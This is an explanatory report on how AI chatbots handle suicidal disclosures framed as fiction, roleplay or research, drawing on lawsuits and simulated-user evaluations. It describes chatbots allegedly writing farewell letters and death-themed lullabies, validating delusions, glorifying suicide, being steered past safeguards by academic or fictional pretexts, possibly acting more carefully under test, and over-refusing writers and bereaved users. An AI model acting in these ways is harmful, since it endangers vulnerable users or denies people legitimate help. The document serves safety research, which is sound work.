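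In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI wrote that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". He had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, including people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

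PolitiFact reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. The company accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively and has filed the full transcripts under seal. J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, said shifting the blame was disingenuous. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also argues that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death.

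Both accounts imply that ChatGPT often detected the danger, so the two sides mainly dispute what it did next. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times. If ChatGPT pointed him to help more than 100 times, it did so at least about once for every two mentions. OpenAI's argument about misuse is also harder to apply to a user in crisis than to most people who break a rule. A user who gets an answer by pretending to ask about a character has misled the chatbot, but he may also be in the condition its safeguards are meant to detect.

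No court appears to have ruled on these allegations. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', at the end of January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

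### Speaking through someone else

None of the well-known cases is a clear example of distance, in which a person in danger tells the truth about herself through a character. That doesn't mean it is rare, because a lawyer who wants to prove that a company should have known a user was in danger needs messages that plainly say so. If a girl wrote only about a heroine, nobody reading her messages, not even her parents, could be sure she was writing about herself.

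Outside chatbots, people ask embarrassing questions on behalf of "a friend", and therapists let children speak through puppets. The listener can respond within the framing. A doctor can tell the patient what the friend should do, and a therapist can ask the puppet how long it has been sad. The speaker gets a response without admitting anything, and can reveal later that they were talking about themselves if the response was kind.

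A detector that only classifies the framing as fiction or disguise handles this badly. Suppose the girl in message 5, whose heroine shares her name, is using the story for distance. If the chatbot treats the story as fiction and only improves the prose, it misses her disclosure. If it tells her the story is a disguise, it takes away the distance that let her write at all, and she may reply that it was for school. A story used as a pretext calls for more suspicion, because the user is trying to get something that could hurt her. A detector that receives only "my character wants to die" can't tell whether the story is for distance or a pretext.

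The request that follows is sometimes a better guide. If someone asks what the heroine's best friend could say to her, an answer is safe to give whoever the heroine is. The chatbot could respond fully, and perhaps usefully, without first settling that question, though the request doesn't show that she is safe.

### When a roleplay stops being a game

Users can easily drift from fiction into real disclosure during roleplay because they are already speaking in the first person. Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old from Florida whose death led to the first lawsuit of its kind against Character.AI, talked at length with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother told the US Senate that chatbots designed to seem human had manipulated and sexually groomed him in his last months (Garcia, 2025).

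Her lawsuit alleged that he told the character he had thoughts of suicide. It also alleged that in their last exchange he wrote about coming home to the character, who urged him to. Only the first message is recognisable as a disclosure by its wording, so a list of phrases could catch it, although Character.AI announced its pop-up for such phrases only after he had died. The line about coming home would be unremarkable in a romantic scene. It is alarming only to a reader who knows about the earlier disclosure or knows that he died.

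There may be no clear answer to whether Sewell was speaking as himself or as his character. After months of daily roleplay, a teenager may have put so much of himself into his character that he means what he says as both.

Character.AI denied the allegations, according to PolitiFact. In January 2026, the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to reopen it or finalise the settlement. The agreement also covered suits by other families. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The settlement therefore does not establish whether Character.AI should have recognised the disclosures.

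Austin Gordon's use of ChatGPT also began with stories. According to the court documents Cole describes, by late 2024 he called the chatbot "Juniper", it called him "Seeker", and it several times called itself his digital father. His mother sued OpenAI in January 2026, alleging that ChatGPT wrote him a lullaby about his death, modelled on *Goodnight Moon*, a picture book he loved as a child. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* reports the family's claim that ChatGPT romanticised death and acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI called his death tragic and said it was reviewing the filing. The case appears to be pending.

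If the allegation is right, the lullaby was about the user and his own death, not an invented person, so its literary form gave no reason to doubt the risk. A request for a lullaby would normally count as creative writing, and a classifier that has learned to associate rhyme and bedtime imagery with harmless requests could easily get this one wrong. It also matters who first suggested the lullaby. If Gordon asked for it, his silly stories had drifted into something about himself. If ChatGPT offered it, the case also involved suggestion, and a detector that checks only the user's messages might not have noticed anything unusual.

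Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, began using Google's Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with his writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). Within about two months, his father alleges, the conversations had drawn him into violent "missions" and then to suicide. IBTimes UK reports that Gemini called him "my king" and talked as though the two were a couple. The complaint alleges that when he asked directly whether this was roleplay, Gemini treated his reasonable question as a symptom, describing his doubt as a "classic dissociation response".

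Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* gives a different account of the conversations. The company says that Gemini clarified that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and that AI models aren't perfect. The statement doesn't mention roleplay.

Both accounts could be true of different moments, and they concern different questions. A man can know that he is talking to an AI and still believe that the missions it describes are real, so telling him that it is an AI doesn't tell him that the story is invented. Novelists and people with a pretext know whether their framing is true, but if the complaint is accurate, Gavalas didn't know whether there was a framing at all. His question was strong evidence that he no longer recognized the fiction, if it was one, as fiction, and a detector that looked only for words about suicide would have missed the question.

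AI Law Wiki also reports an allegation that Gavalas's account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags for self-harm and violence without any intervention from Google. As with Adam Raine's 377 flags, the total reveals little about what each flag recorded. According to *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026), the complaint accuses Google of failing to deploy suitable safety measures although Gavalas had shown signs of suicidal ideation. His father filed the suit in federal court in March 2026, and it too appears to be pending.

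### Sophie Rottenberg's plain disclosures

In Sophie Rottenberg's conversations, the invented person was the chatbot. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, the 29-year-old health policy analyst used a prompt she had found on Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. She talked to Harry as herself, and told it that she had suicidal thoughts and that they were getting in the way of her recovery. ChatGPT replied with a six-step plan that included professional help and 988, the American crisis line. She died in February 2025.

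The Harry persona didn't make her messages ambiguous because, unlike the user in the captain's scene, she wrote as herself. Only the chatbot played a role, that of the helper, as it does in many conversations where people want support. Checking who "I" referred to would have been enough for a detector to get this right, but treating the whole conversation as roleplay because it contained a persona would have been a serious mistake.

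A persona can still affect what happens after a disclosure. Whiteside told Frances that people in crisis share scripts online for creating chatbot therapists, and that some include an instruction not to refer the user to anyone else. Sophie's ChatGPT did refer her, but her parents, her best friend and her human therapist didn't know how much danger she was in. Her mother learned about Harry months later, when the friend asked to see the laptop.

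### What a handful of cases can establish

One well-documented conversation is enough to show that a person in real danger can present a disclosure as fiction. If the complaint quotes the Raine messages accurately, a teenager in danger claimed a fictional purpose just after the chatbot had suggested one. The sealed transcripts could change how important that exchange looks, but they are unlikely to show that it never happened.

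Nobody can tell from these cases how common each route is. The San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits, some of them about harms other than suicide, while OpenAI estimates that more than a million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent every week. The public cases are also unrepresentative. For a case to become public, somebody has to be harmed, a relative usually has to find the chats, and a lawyer or journalist has to think them clear enough to use. The Raines say they would never have known about ChatGPT's role if they hadn't searched Adam's devices. Pretexts are easy to spot in such records because the user also makes plain disclosures. When someone uses a story, role or hypothetical to keep the subject at a distance, the chats may contain nothing that a stranger would recognise as a disclosure. People who used a story to approach the subject and then got help have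 no reason to sue anyone.

The cases also don't show that better detection would have saved anyone. Sophie's mother believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, and that Sophie might still be alive. That is possible, but nobody can check it. Whiteside, however, describes the suicidal state as a kind of tunnel vision that may look very different a few days or even hours later, and counts blocking access to a person's preferred method among the most effective forms of prevention. On that view, withholding an answer at the right time could help even if the chatbot never learned whether the question was really about a fictional character.

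In response, OpenAI points to Adam's years of suicidal thoughts and the repeated referrals. If ChatGPT did refer him more than 100 times, recognising the danger was not enough in his case. Only controlled tests can help show whether his remark about a character changed the answer he got that evening. They would send a chatbot the same messages with and without the remark.

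## What happens when a distressed user turns to a fictional or academic framing

A user might tell a chatbot that she wants to die, and ten messages later ask it to write a farewell letter from a character in her novel. The request would look ordinary on its own, but a chatbot normally receives the whole conversation each time it replies, so it could take the disclosure into account. Researchers have tested whether chatbots do this, mostly with simulated users (language models that play people in distress).

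### How much an earlier disclosure should count

The effect is easiest to calculate in odds. Odds of 1 to 1 mean that a user is as likely to be at risk as not, and odds of 1 to 5 mean that there is one chance in six. By Bayes' rule, a new message changes the odds like this:

odds after the message = odds before the message × *L*,

where *L* is the chance that a person at risk would send the message, divided by the chance that someone who is not at risk would send it.

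If a writer who is safe is five times as likely to ask for the letter as a person at risk, *L* is one fifth, and the request divides the odds that the user is at risk by five, whatever they were before. Nobody appears to have measured the real ratio.

| What the user has said before | Chance of risk before the request | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of risk after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
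| Nothing that suggests risk | 0.15% | 1 to 666 | 1 to 3,328 | 0.03% |
| A disclosure that makes risk an even bet | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Several plain disclosures | 95% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 5 | 79% |

The 0.15% is OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so it is a rough proxy for the risk among users who have given no sign. The other two starting points are invented.

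The same request is more than 500 times as likely to come from someone at risk in the second row, where it follows a disclosure, as in the first. The story still lowers the chance of risk from 50% to 17%, so a chatbot that ignored it would be too suspicious of novelists. But if the chatbot took the story as proof of safety, it would be wrong about one in six of these users.

The answer depends on the assumed ratio. If a safe writer were only twice as likely to send the request, the even bet would fall to 33%, and if she were 20 times as likely, it would fall to 5%. In the first row, a person at risk could even be more likely than others to send it, because most people who use a chatbot never ask for a farewell letter of any kind. But a person at risk would have to be about 130 times as likely as anyone else to send the request for a user with no earlier sign to reach 17%. The earlier disclosure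 therefore matters a great deal under any plausible ratio.

Once a user has claimed to be writing a novel, she will go on mentioning it whether or not the claim is true, so her second and third requests add little evidence that she is safe. Dividing by five again for each further request would therefore be a mistake. Three divisions would reduce the even bet to less than 1%, and a detector that counts every chapter of a long story as fresh evidence can make a user look much safer than she is.

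The timing of a claim that a request is for fiction is less informative than it may seem. Users who first mention a character after a chatbot refuses a request are sometimes using the fiction as a pretext, but a novelist will also explain herself after a refusal. Anything the user said earlier about their own distress should keep the estimate of risk high. Adam Raine had made such disclosures before he mentioned a character, according to his family's complaint.

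A chat model doesn't work through this calculation when it writes a reply. We can tell whether it uses the earlier evidence only by checking whether that evidence changes its answer to the later request.

### Transluce's 50,000 conversations

The largest test of this situation, published in August 2026, comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. According to Axios' *Study*, Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours related to mental health. The test covered 77 model variants, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*.

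Current chatbots almost never explicitly encouraged suicide. By contrast, Digital Trends reports that older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, went along with users' delusions in as many as 82% of the simulations. That figure suggests the older models were much worse with vulnerable users in general, though it doesn't measure how often they encouraged suicide.

Most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes, stories about suicide and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Digital Trends also lists roleplay about the user's own death, and reports that models frequently treated a clearly personal request as an ordinary writing task. Neither outlet gives an overall or per-model rate, so the models counted in "most" could be helping in a tenth of such conversations or in nearly all of them.

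Often the reply also suggested seeking support. Axios reports that a model may give this advice and supply a suicide-related story or help with practical preparations for death in the same response. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the material without the advice. But because the two can appear together, a test can't measure safety just by looking for a helpline number. In the audit of the AI therapist Ash, a conversation passed if Ash had offered crisis resources, so a chatbot that offered a helpline and then wrote the user's farewell letter would also have passed.

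These mixed replies suggest that the earlier messages only partly influence the model. It adds a paragraph of concern because of the user's distress, but writes much the same letter as it would have for a novelist.

Some of the help may have been harmless or even useful. If a user in danger asks for a scene in which the heroine tells her sister how she feels, writing it could help the user do the same. But writing a farewell letter that the user could leave for their own sister could help the user prepare for suicide, and the Columbia form counts writing a suicide note as a preparatory act. A single rate for "help with suicide-related writing" would combine the two kinds of help.

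Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, gave Axios an example from outside the simulations. While she was doing the research, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, which included predictions of how Schwettmann might react. The presence of a real person from the user's life is one cue that might make a reader doubt the fictional framing. Axios doesn't report whether the friend was at risk or what else the friend had told Claude, so the example doesn't show that Claude missed a disclosure.

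Transluce worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models it tested. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. These patterns are a better basis for a simulation than guesswork, but the companies controlled what Transluce received and have an interest in the results. OpenAI told Axios that the report showed "encouraging progress", and Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards work and where they can improve.

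According to Axios, every simulated user was in distress. The results therefore can't show whether the models that refused to write a farewell letter would also have refused a novelist who wasn't in distress. Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026, and other researchers could then add novelists to the test.

### Anthropic's tests of longer conversations

Anthropic publishes separate figures for single messages, longer conversations and conversations that had already gone wrong. The table shows how often three of its models responded appropriately in tests from late 2025.

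| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Real conversations that had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models are within two percentage points of each other on single messages, but in longer conversations the best and worst are 30 points apart. Testing only single messages would have made Opus 4.1 look nearly as safe as its successors.

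Length doesn't explain all of the drop. The test of longer conversations penalises both over-refusing and over-sharing, which is a stricter standard than responding well to one plain message. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the conversations involved a story, roleplay or a claim of research.

The last column comes from the test in which each model continued conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. A chatbot is in a similar position when it has already written three chapters of a user's suicide story before the danger becomes clear. Opus 4.5 recovered in most of the test conversations, so a bad start doesn't force a model to continue badly. Anthropic cautions that the test measures recovery from an older model's mistakes, not how often Claude handles a conversation well from the beginning.

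Recovery also seems to depend on the subject. In a similar Anthropic test on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 16.5%. Anthropic did not select those conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. But a long collaboration on a story could easily resemble them more than it resembles an open crisis, since the user is pleased with the work and nobody has mentioned a problem.

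Anthropic designed the tests and ran them on its own models, and it has a commercial interest in good results. It ran them without the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives on Claude.ai before a conversation starts. Those instructions include guidance on sensitive conversations, so Claude may do better on Claude.ai than the table shows.

### Whether risk rises from one message to the next

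In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored every chatbot reply separately, since an overall score for a conversation doesn't show when the chatbot went wrong. Their system, SIM-VAIL, gave a simulated user one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or glorifying distress. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. Another language model rated each reply from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

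The scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest with users who had mania or psychosis and more gradually with depressed users. The team also grouped the conversations by whether the risk stayed low, built up gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models.

The study's design could account for some of the rise. The researchers instructed the simulated user to plan messages that were likely to produce a safety failure, so the later messages may have been harder to answer well. Each conversation also stopped once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, so many ended on a bad reply, which could have raised the scores for later turns. But the conversations that lasted all ten turns were mostly those in which the chatbot hadn't failed, and these would have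 lowered the scores. The results show that a test of one message would have missed much of the concerning behaviour, but not that safeguards weaken with length alone.

SIM-VAIL also included healthy simulated users with the same six aims, and the chatbots' replies to them scored as less concerning. Chatbots may behave worse with vulnerable people, or the same reply may be more dangerous to a vulnerable person and the rating model may have taken this into account. None of the six aims was to write fiction, so even this comparison doesn't include novelists.

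The authors work at universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI. Microsoft makes Copilot, which was not among the nine chatbots tested.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent chatbots in longer conversations. Most of the team works for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. They simulated six people, from teenagers to an elderly person, at two stages, passive suicidal thoughts and explicit planning. The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each with general chatbots and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, in the versions available to the public. A language model then flagged harmful behaviour, such as discouraging a user from seeing other people.

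On average, it flagged 15.1 instances per conversation in the companion apps and 5.0 in the general chatbots. The general chatbots ranged from 12.0 for Grok 4.3 to 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. Nearly half of the conversations with each of the two safest models still contained at least one flag. When users moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the companion apps more often glorified suicide or helped the user towards it. A user who has disclosed a plan should instead get a more cautious reply.

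People can also play the simulated users. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company mpathic, in which 50 clinicians played users in 300 roleplays of 10 to 15 turns with six leading models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Clinicians have met many people who only hint at their distress, so they may play such people better than a language model does. But mpathic sells evaluations to AI developers, so it stands to gain from a finding that only careful clinical testing reveals these failures.

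### Academic framings and accounts posing as teenagers

In 2025, Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University found that several chatbots often dropped their safeguards when users presented a request as academic, even if those users had begun by stating a wish to self-harm (Los Angeles Times, *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent*, 2025). In their 2026 tests, they found stronger safeguards for suicide and self-harm but weak ones for most other conditions, including substance use (Northeastern University, *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*).

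The 2025 result is the clearest example of a chatbot failing to use earlier evidence, because the disclosure and the academic claim were in the same conversation. After the researchers reported the problem, the companies changed their models so that the same prompts no longer worked. This doesn't show that the models now give proper weight to an earlier disclosure, but the stronger results for suicide in 2026 suggest that the companies did more than fix those particular prompts.

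The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that ChatGPT gave accounts posing as 13-year-olds harmful material about drugs, self-harm and suicide. AP reports that the chatbot volunteered further information nearly half the time. Fortune (2025) notes that the study did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its researchers were looking for failures, so their figures don't show how often a real teenager would get such answers.

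Ryan McBain, who led the study of 30 questions about suicide described earlier, doubts that this kind of trickery is common in real use, according to TribLive. He may be right, but a user who isn't trying to trick anyone can also write a story for weeks, or start asking about a character because writing "I" has become too hard. A chatbot that gives too little weight to earlier messages will fail that user too.

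### Why chatbots fail to use what they have

Models plausibly respond this way because they give the latest request the most weight. Companies train chat models to do what users ask, and "write the letter Anna leaves for her sister" is an unusually clear instruction. The user may have expressed distress many messages earlier, and may not have asked for anything at the time. Transluce's mixed replies fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that gave full weight to the distress and wrongly treated a helpline number as a sufficient response. None of the tests above can show which explanation is right.

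A simple experiment could test whether an earlier disclosure changes how a chatbot responds to a fictional request. Researchers would send the same request for Anna's letter after three different conversations: one in which the user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, one of the same length about gardening, and one with no earlier messages. If the chatbot wrote the same letter each time, the disclosure would have had no effect on the task. If it became more cautious after the gardening conversation too, length would explain part of the change. Repeating the experiment with different disclosures would show how much each one affects the response.

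Roleplay may add another difficulty. A user who has asked a chatbot to stay in character will usually be annoyed if it steps out, and companies train chat models partly on people's preferences. This training seems likely to teach a model to stay in character when it should stop, but these tests don't measure its effect. The closest evidence comes from Liao and colleagues, who tested three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a bullying cheerleader and a therapist) on the same underlying model. Their test can show whether one character is more dangerous than another, but not whether playing a character makes the model more dangerous, because it didn't include the model without a character. Grok 4.3 played no character and still did about as badly as some of the companion apps, so roleplay can't be the only cause of such failures.

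OpenAI's explanation is that safeguards can become less reliable as a chat grows longer. SIM-VAIL's rising scores are consistent with this. So are the results that the Raine family's lawyers cite, in which GPT-4o did much worse in long dialogues than on single prompts. In both cases, however, the longer conversations may also have contained harder requests.

There is also evidence that safeguards don't always weaken as a conversation gets longer, and can even become stronger. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models on a simulated user with delusions, in conversations that ran to 116 turns. According to 404 Media, the safer models became more cautious as the chats went on. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that GPT-5.2 refused to draft a letter based on the user's delusions and offered to write a different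 one. It had evidently used the earlier messages to interpret a writing task, as a chatbot would need to do with the farewell letter. However, the user's delusions were probably easier to recognise than a disclosure followed by a claim about a novel.

A model's own earlier replies may matter more than the number of messages. Anthropic's continuation test relies on a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and models differ greatly in how well they recover from bad replies. To show that consistency causes the problem, Anthropic would also have to give the models the same conversations with good replies in place of the bad ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues came closer to testing a cause when they intervened after a conversation had begun to escalate and found that this reduced concerning behaviour. If a chatbot's early replies influence its later ones, it may be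 best for the chatbot to ask about Anna's letter before writing the first draft.

### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people or language models pretending to be in distress. In research on suicide notes, healthy people who wrote imitations stated the intention to die more openly than people who died by suicide. If clinicians and language models do the same, simulated users will be easier to recognise than real ones, and chatbots will do better in these tests than they would with real users.

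Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how realistic the study's simulated exchanges were. Of the 488 ratings, 44% were "reads as genuine", 36% were "broadly plausible", and 1% were "clearly artificial". That is a good result, but the clinicians judged believability without comparing the exchanges to a matched set of real ones. The simulated suicide notes were believable too, since psychiatric trainees couldn't tell them from genuine ones.

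The same clinicians often disagreed about the chatbots' behaviour. When two clinicians rated the same reply for concerning behaviour, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between a clinician's ratings and the rating model's was 0.49. The rating model is therefore about as good a guide as another clinician, but neither's rating of a single reply is very reliable. Averages over hundreds of conversations are more trustworthy.

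A chatbot that suspects it is being tested may also behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no example of a chatbot recognising that it was in an automated audit. However, a judge can detect this only if the reply reveals it, so a suspicion could change the reply without being noticed. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing how cautious a model's replies are in real and simulated conversations on the same subjects.

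The choice of model to play the user creates another problem. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and Claude models scored the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also rated safest, averaging 1.02 on the ten-point scale, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. When the team used GPT-5 to play the users and score the replies instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. The researchers conclude that its lead was not due to Claude models judging a Claude model. That is probably right, but 1.9 and 3.02 come from different judges, and a fair comparison would have GPT-5 score all nine chatbots.

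Simulated conversations are also short, with a median of eight turns in SIM-VAIL. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most conversations in their trial runs had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth, though this settling may reflect a limitation of the language model that played the user. Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages, according to NPR. No test described here is nearly that long, so none shows how a chatbot would treat a story that a user had been writing with it for months.

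Real conversations avoid the problem of pretence but are hard to get. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 69 expressions of suicidal or self-harm thoughts, according to NDTV Profit's *A Tale Of Two Emotions*. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These people came forward because something had gone wrong, so the rates would presumably be lower among users in general.

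Even these logs can't show how chatbots respond to disclosures inside a story. The researchers counted only explicit statements about the user's own intentions, and they give song lyrics about suicide as an example of what to exclude. This is a reasonable way to keep the labels reliable, but if one of the 19 sent the lyrics because they described how she felt, her message was not counted among the 69.

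## What each error costs, and where to set the threshold

When the evidence about a user is ambiguous, the makers of a detector have to decide whether to risk a false alarm or a missed disclosure. There is a good argument for risking the false alarm if the detector only shows a banner, because a banner only annoys a novelist, while a missed disclosure may end in a death. The argument is weaker if the detector ends the conversation or sends the police to someone's door, partly because these responses can also hurt people who really are at risk.

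### What a missed disclosure costs

A chatbot that misses a disclosure may supply something harmful, as the Raine family alleges ChatGPT did after their son said he was working on a character. It may also reinforce despair. In a conversation simulated by Liao and colleagues, an elderly widow told a Character.AI companion about preparations for her own death. The companion called the preparations "loving" and "beautiful" and gave her no crisis resource in 20 turns. A real user could have received the same replies.

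When a chatbot misses a real disclosure, the user may also lose a chance of human help. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. A third did so because they feared other people's judgment, and a quarter because they didn't want to be a burden. Such people may tell only the chatbot. Afterwards, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Some would no doubt have done so anyway, and only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts at the time, so the survey can't show how much help someone in the gravest danger loses when a disclosure is missed.

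One respondent had asked a chatbot how to tell whether a 41-year-old woman had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. The respondent was asking about their own condition, although the question reads like one from a student or a worried sister. This is an example of a person in crisis using the third person with a chatbot, which the public court cases do not clearly show. The question did not, however, disclose suicidal thoughts.

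Most missed disclosures do not end in death. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle et al., 2024) cites an estimate of 703,000 suicides worldwide in 2019. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week, and ChatGPT's users are only about a tenth of the world's population. The great majority of that million must therefore survive the year. This means the average harm from a missed disclosure is well below the worst case, though it may still be high.

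### What a false alarm costs, and to whom

How much a false alarm harms a writer depends on what the system does. A novelist can close a banner in a second, but she may lose an evening's work if the chatbot refuses to go on. In *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one writer complains that ChatGPT would not give feedback on a scene where a character watches a stabbing. The complaint is unverified, and the scene isn't about suicide, but a refusal to write Anna's letter would interrupt the work in the same way.

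Researchers and clinicians don't get an answer when a model mistakes their question for a crisis disclosure. They can usually find it elsewhere, so they mostly lose time, but the next source may be worse, and a nurse with a patient waiting may not have time to look.

Bereaved people are likely to use the words a detector looks for. If a man writes about his brother's suicide and gets a crisis number in reply, the chatbot has treated his grief as a sign of crisis. There is little direct evidence on how this feels. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a woman who began having very personal conversations with ChatGPT after a parent died in an accident. The first time she triggered its safeguards, she felt ashamed because she took the reply to mean she had said something inappropriate. The study doesn't report what she had written, so her message may not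 have been about her parent.

People who have had suicidal thoughts for years are a different case, because they are at risk and a flag on their messages is not strictly a false alarm. But such a person may be in no more danger tonight than last month, and if every mention of these thoughts brings an emergency response, she may stop mentioning them. A user in the forum thread who refers to past attempts reports doing this. The user says ChatGPT has saved their life twice but now answers confidences with the numbers of helplines they have already tried, so they have stopped showing it any emotion. This is one unverified account from a forum where people go to complain. If it is typical, a detector that responds too strongly to old and stable thoughts will have less evidence to detect when the danger rises.

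### How users take a refusal

Tang and colleagues also surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, who rated the effect of refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. The ratings varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. The researchers drew the examples mainly from news stories and online complaints, which probably made refusals look worse than they usually are.

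Both groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term ones (3.49). One man told Tang and colleagues that he had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but now thinks it was right. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another man remarked that alcohol tires him more than it did when he was young, and he felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. A user's annoyance is therefore a poor measure of the harm an intervention does, since it may fade if the advice was good and the user could follow it.

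A refusal may do more harm to someone who is already in distress. A therapist in the same study expected that a hopeless person would read it as proof that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and quotes users who found refusals arbitrary or unsettling. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how common the harm is.

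Part of the problem may be how models learn to refuse. *Risk and Refusal* used data without suicidal disclosures to find a pattern in models' internal activity that accompanies refusals in general. The same pattern predicted when the models would refuse to engage with a disclosure, and contributed to those refusals. So a model may respond to "I want to die" partly as it would to a request for something forbidden. The paper warns that fewer refusals don't guarantee better answers, because a chatbot can engage warmly and still overlook the distress or agree with a harmful belief.

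A filter outside the model can correctly detect that a conversation is about a crisis and still make the user's situation worse by blocking the reply. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, content filters blanked some of the replies from Anthropic's Claude Fable models. The test scores a blank as zero, on the assumption that someone in crisis experiences silence as abandonment. That assumption seems fair. Fable 5.1 scored higher overall than the older Fable 5 (0.716 against 0.694) because it replied more often. On the 668 tasks that both models answered, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse (0.726 against 0.749).

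### A model that stopped inviting people to talk

Chatbots can also withdraw without refusing. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 American therapists and trainees test the open-source model OLMo-2-32b. The team wrote statements expressing seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, such as hopelessness, a past attempt and past self-injury, and arranged them in five orders to make five fictional clients. Each therapist played several clients and rephrased every statement. The therapists marked 829 replies in total for whether they did each of five things clinicians expect.

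| What the reply did | How often |
|---|---|
| Expressed empathy | Nearly always |
| Encouraged the user to seek support in general | Nearly always |
| Named a specific resource, such as a helpline | 41% |
| Acknowledged the risk (first turn) | 27% for past suicidal thoughts, 85% for past self-injury |
| Invited the user to go on talking about it | 14% |

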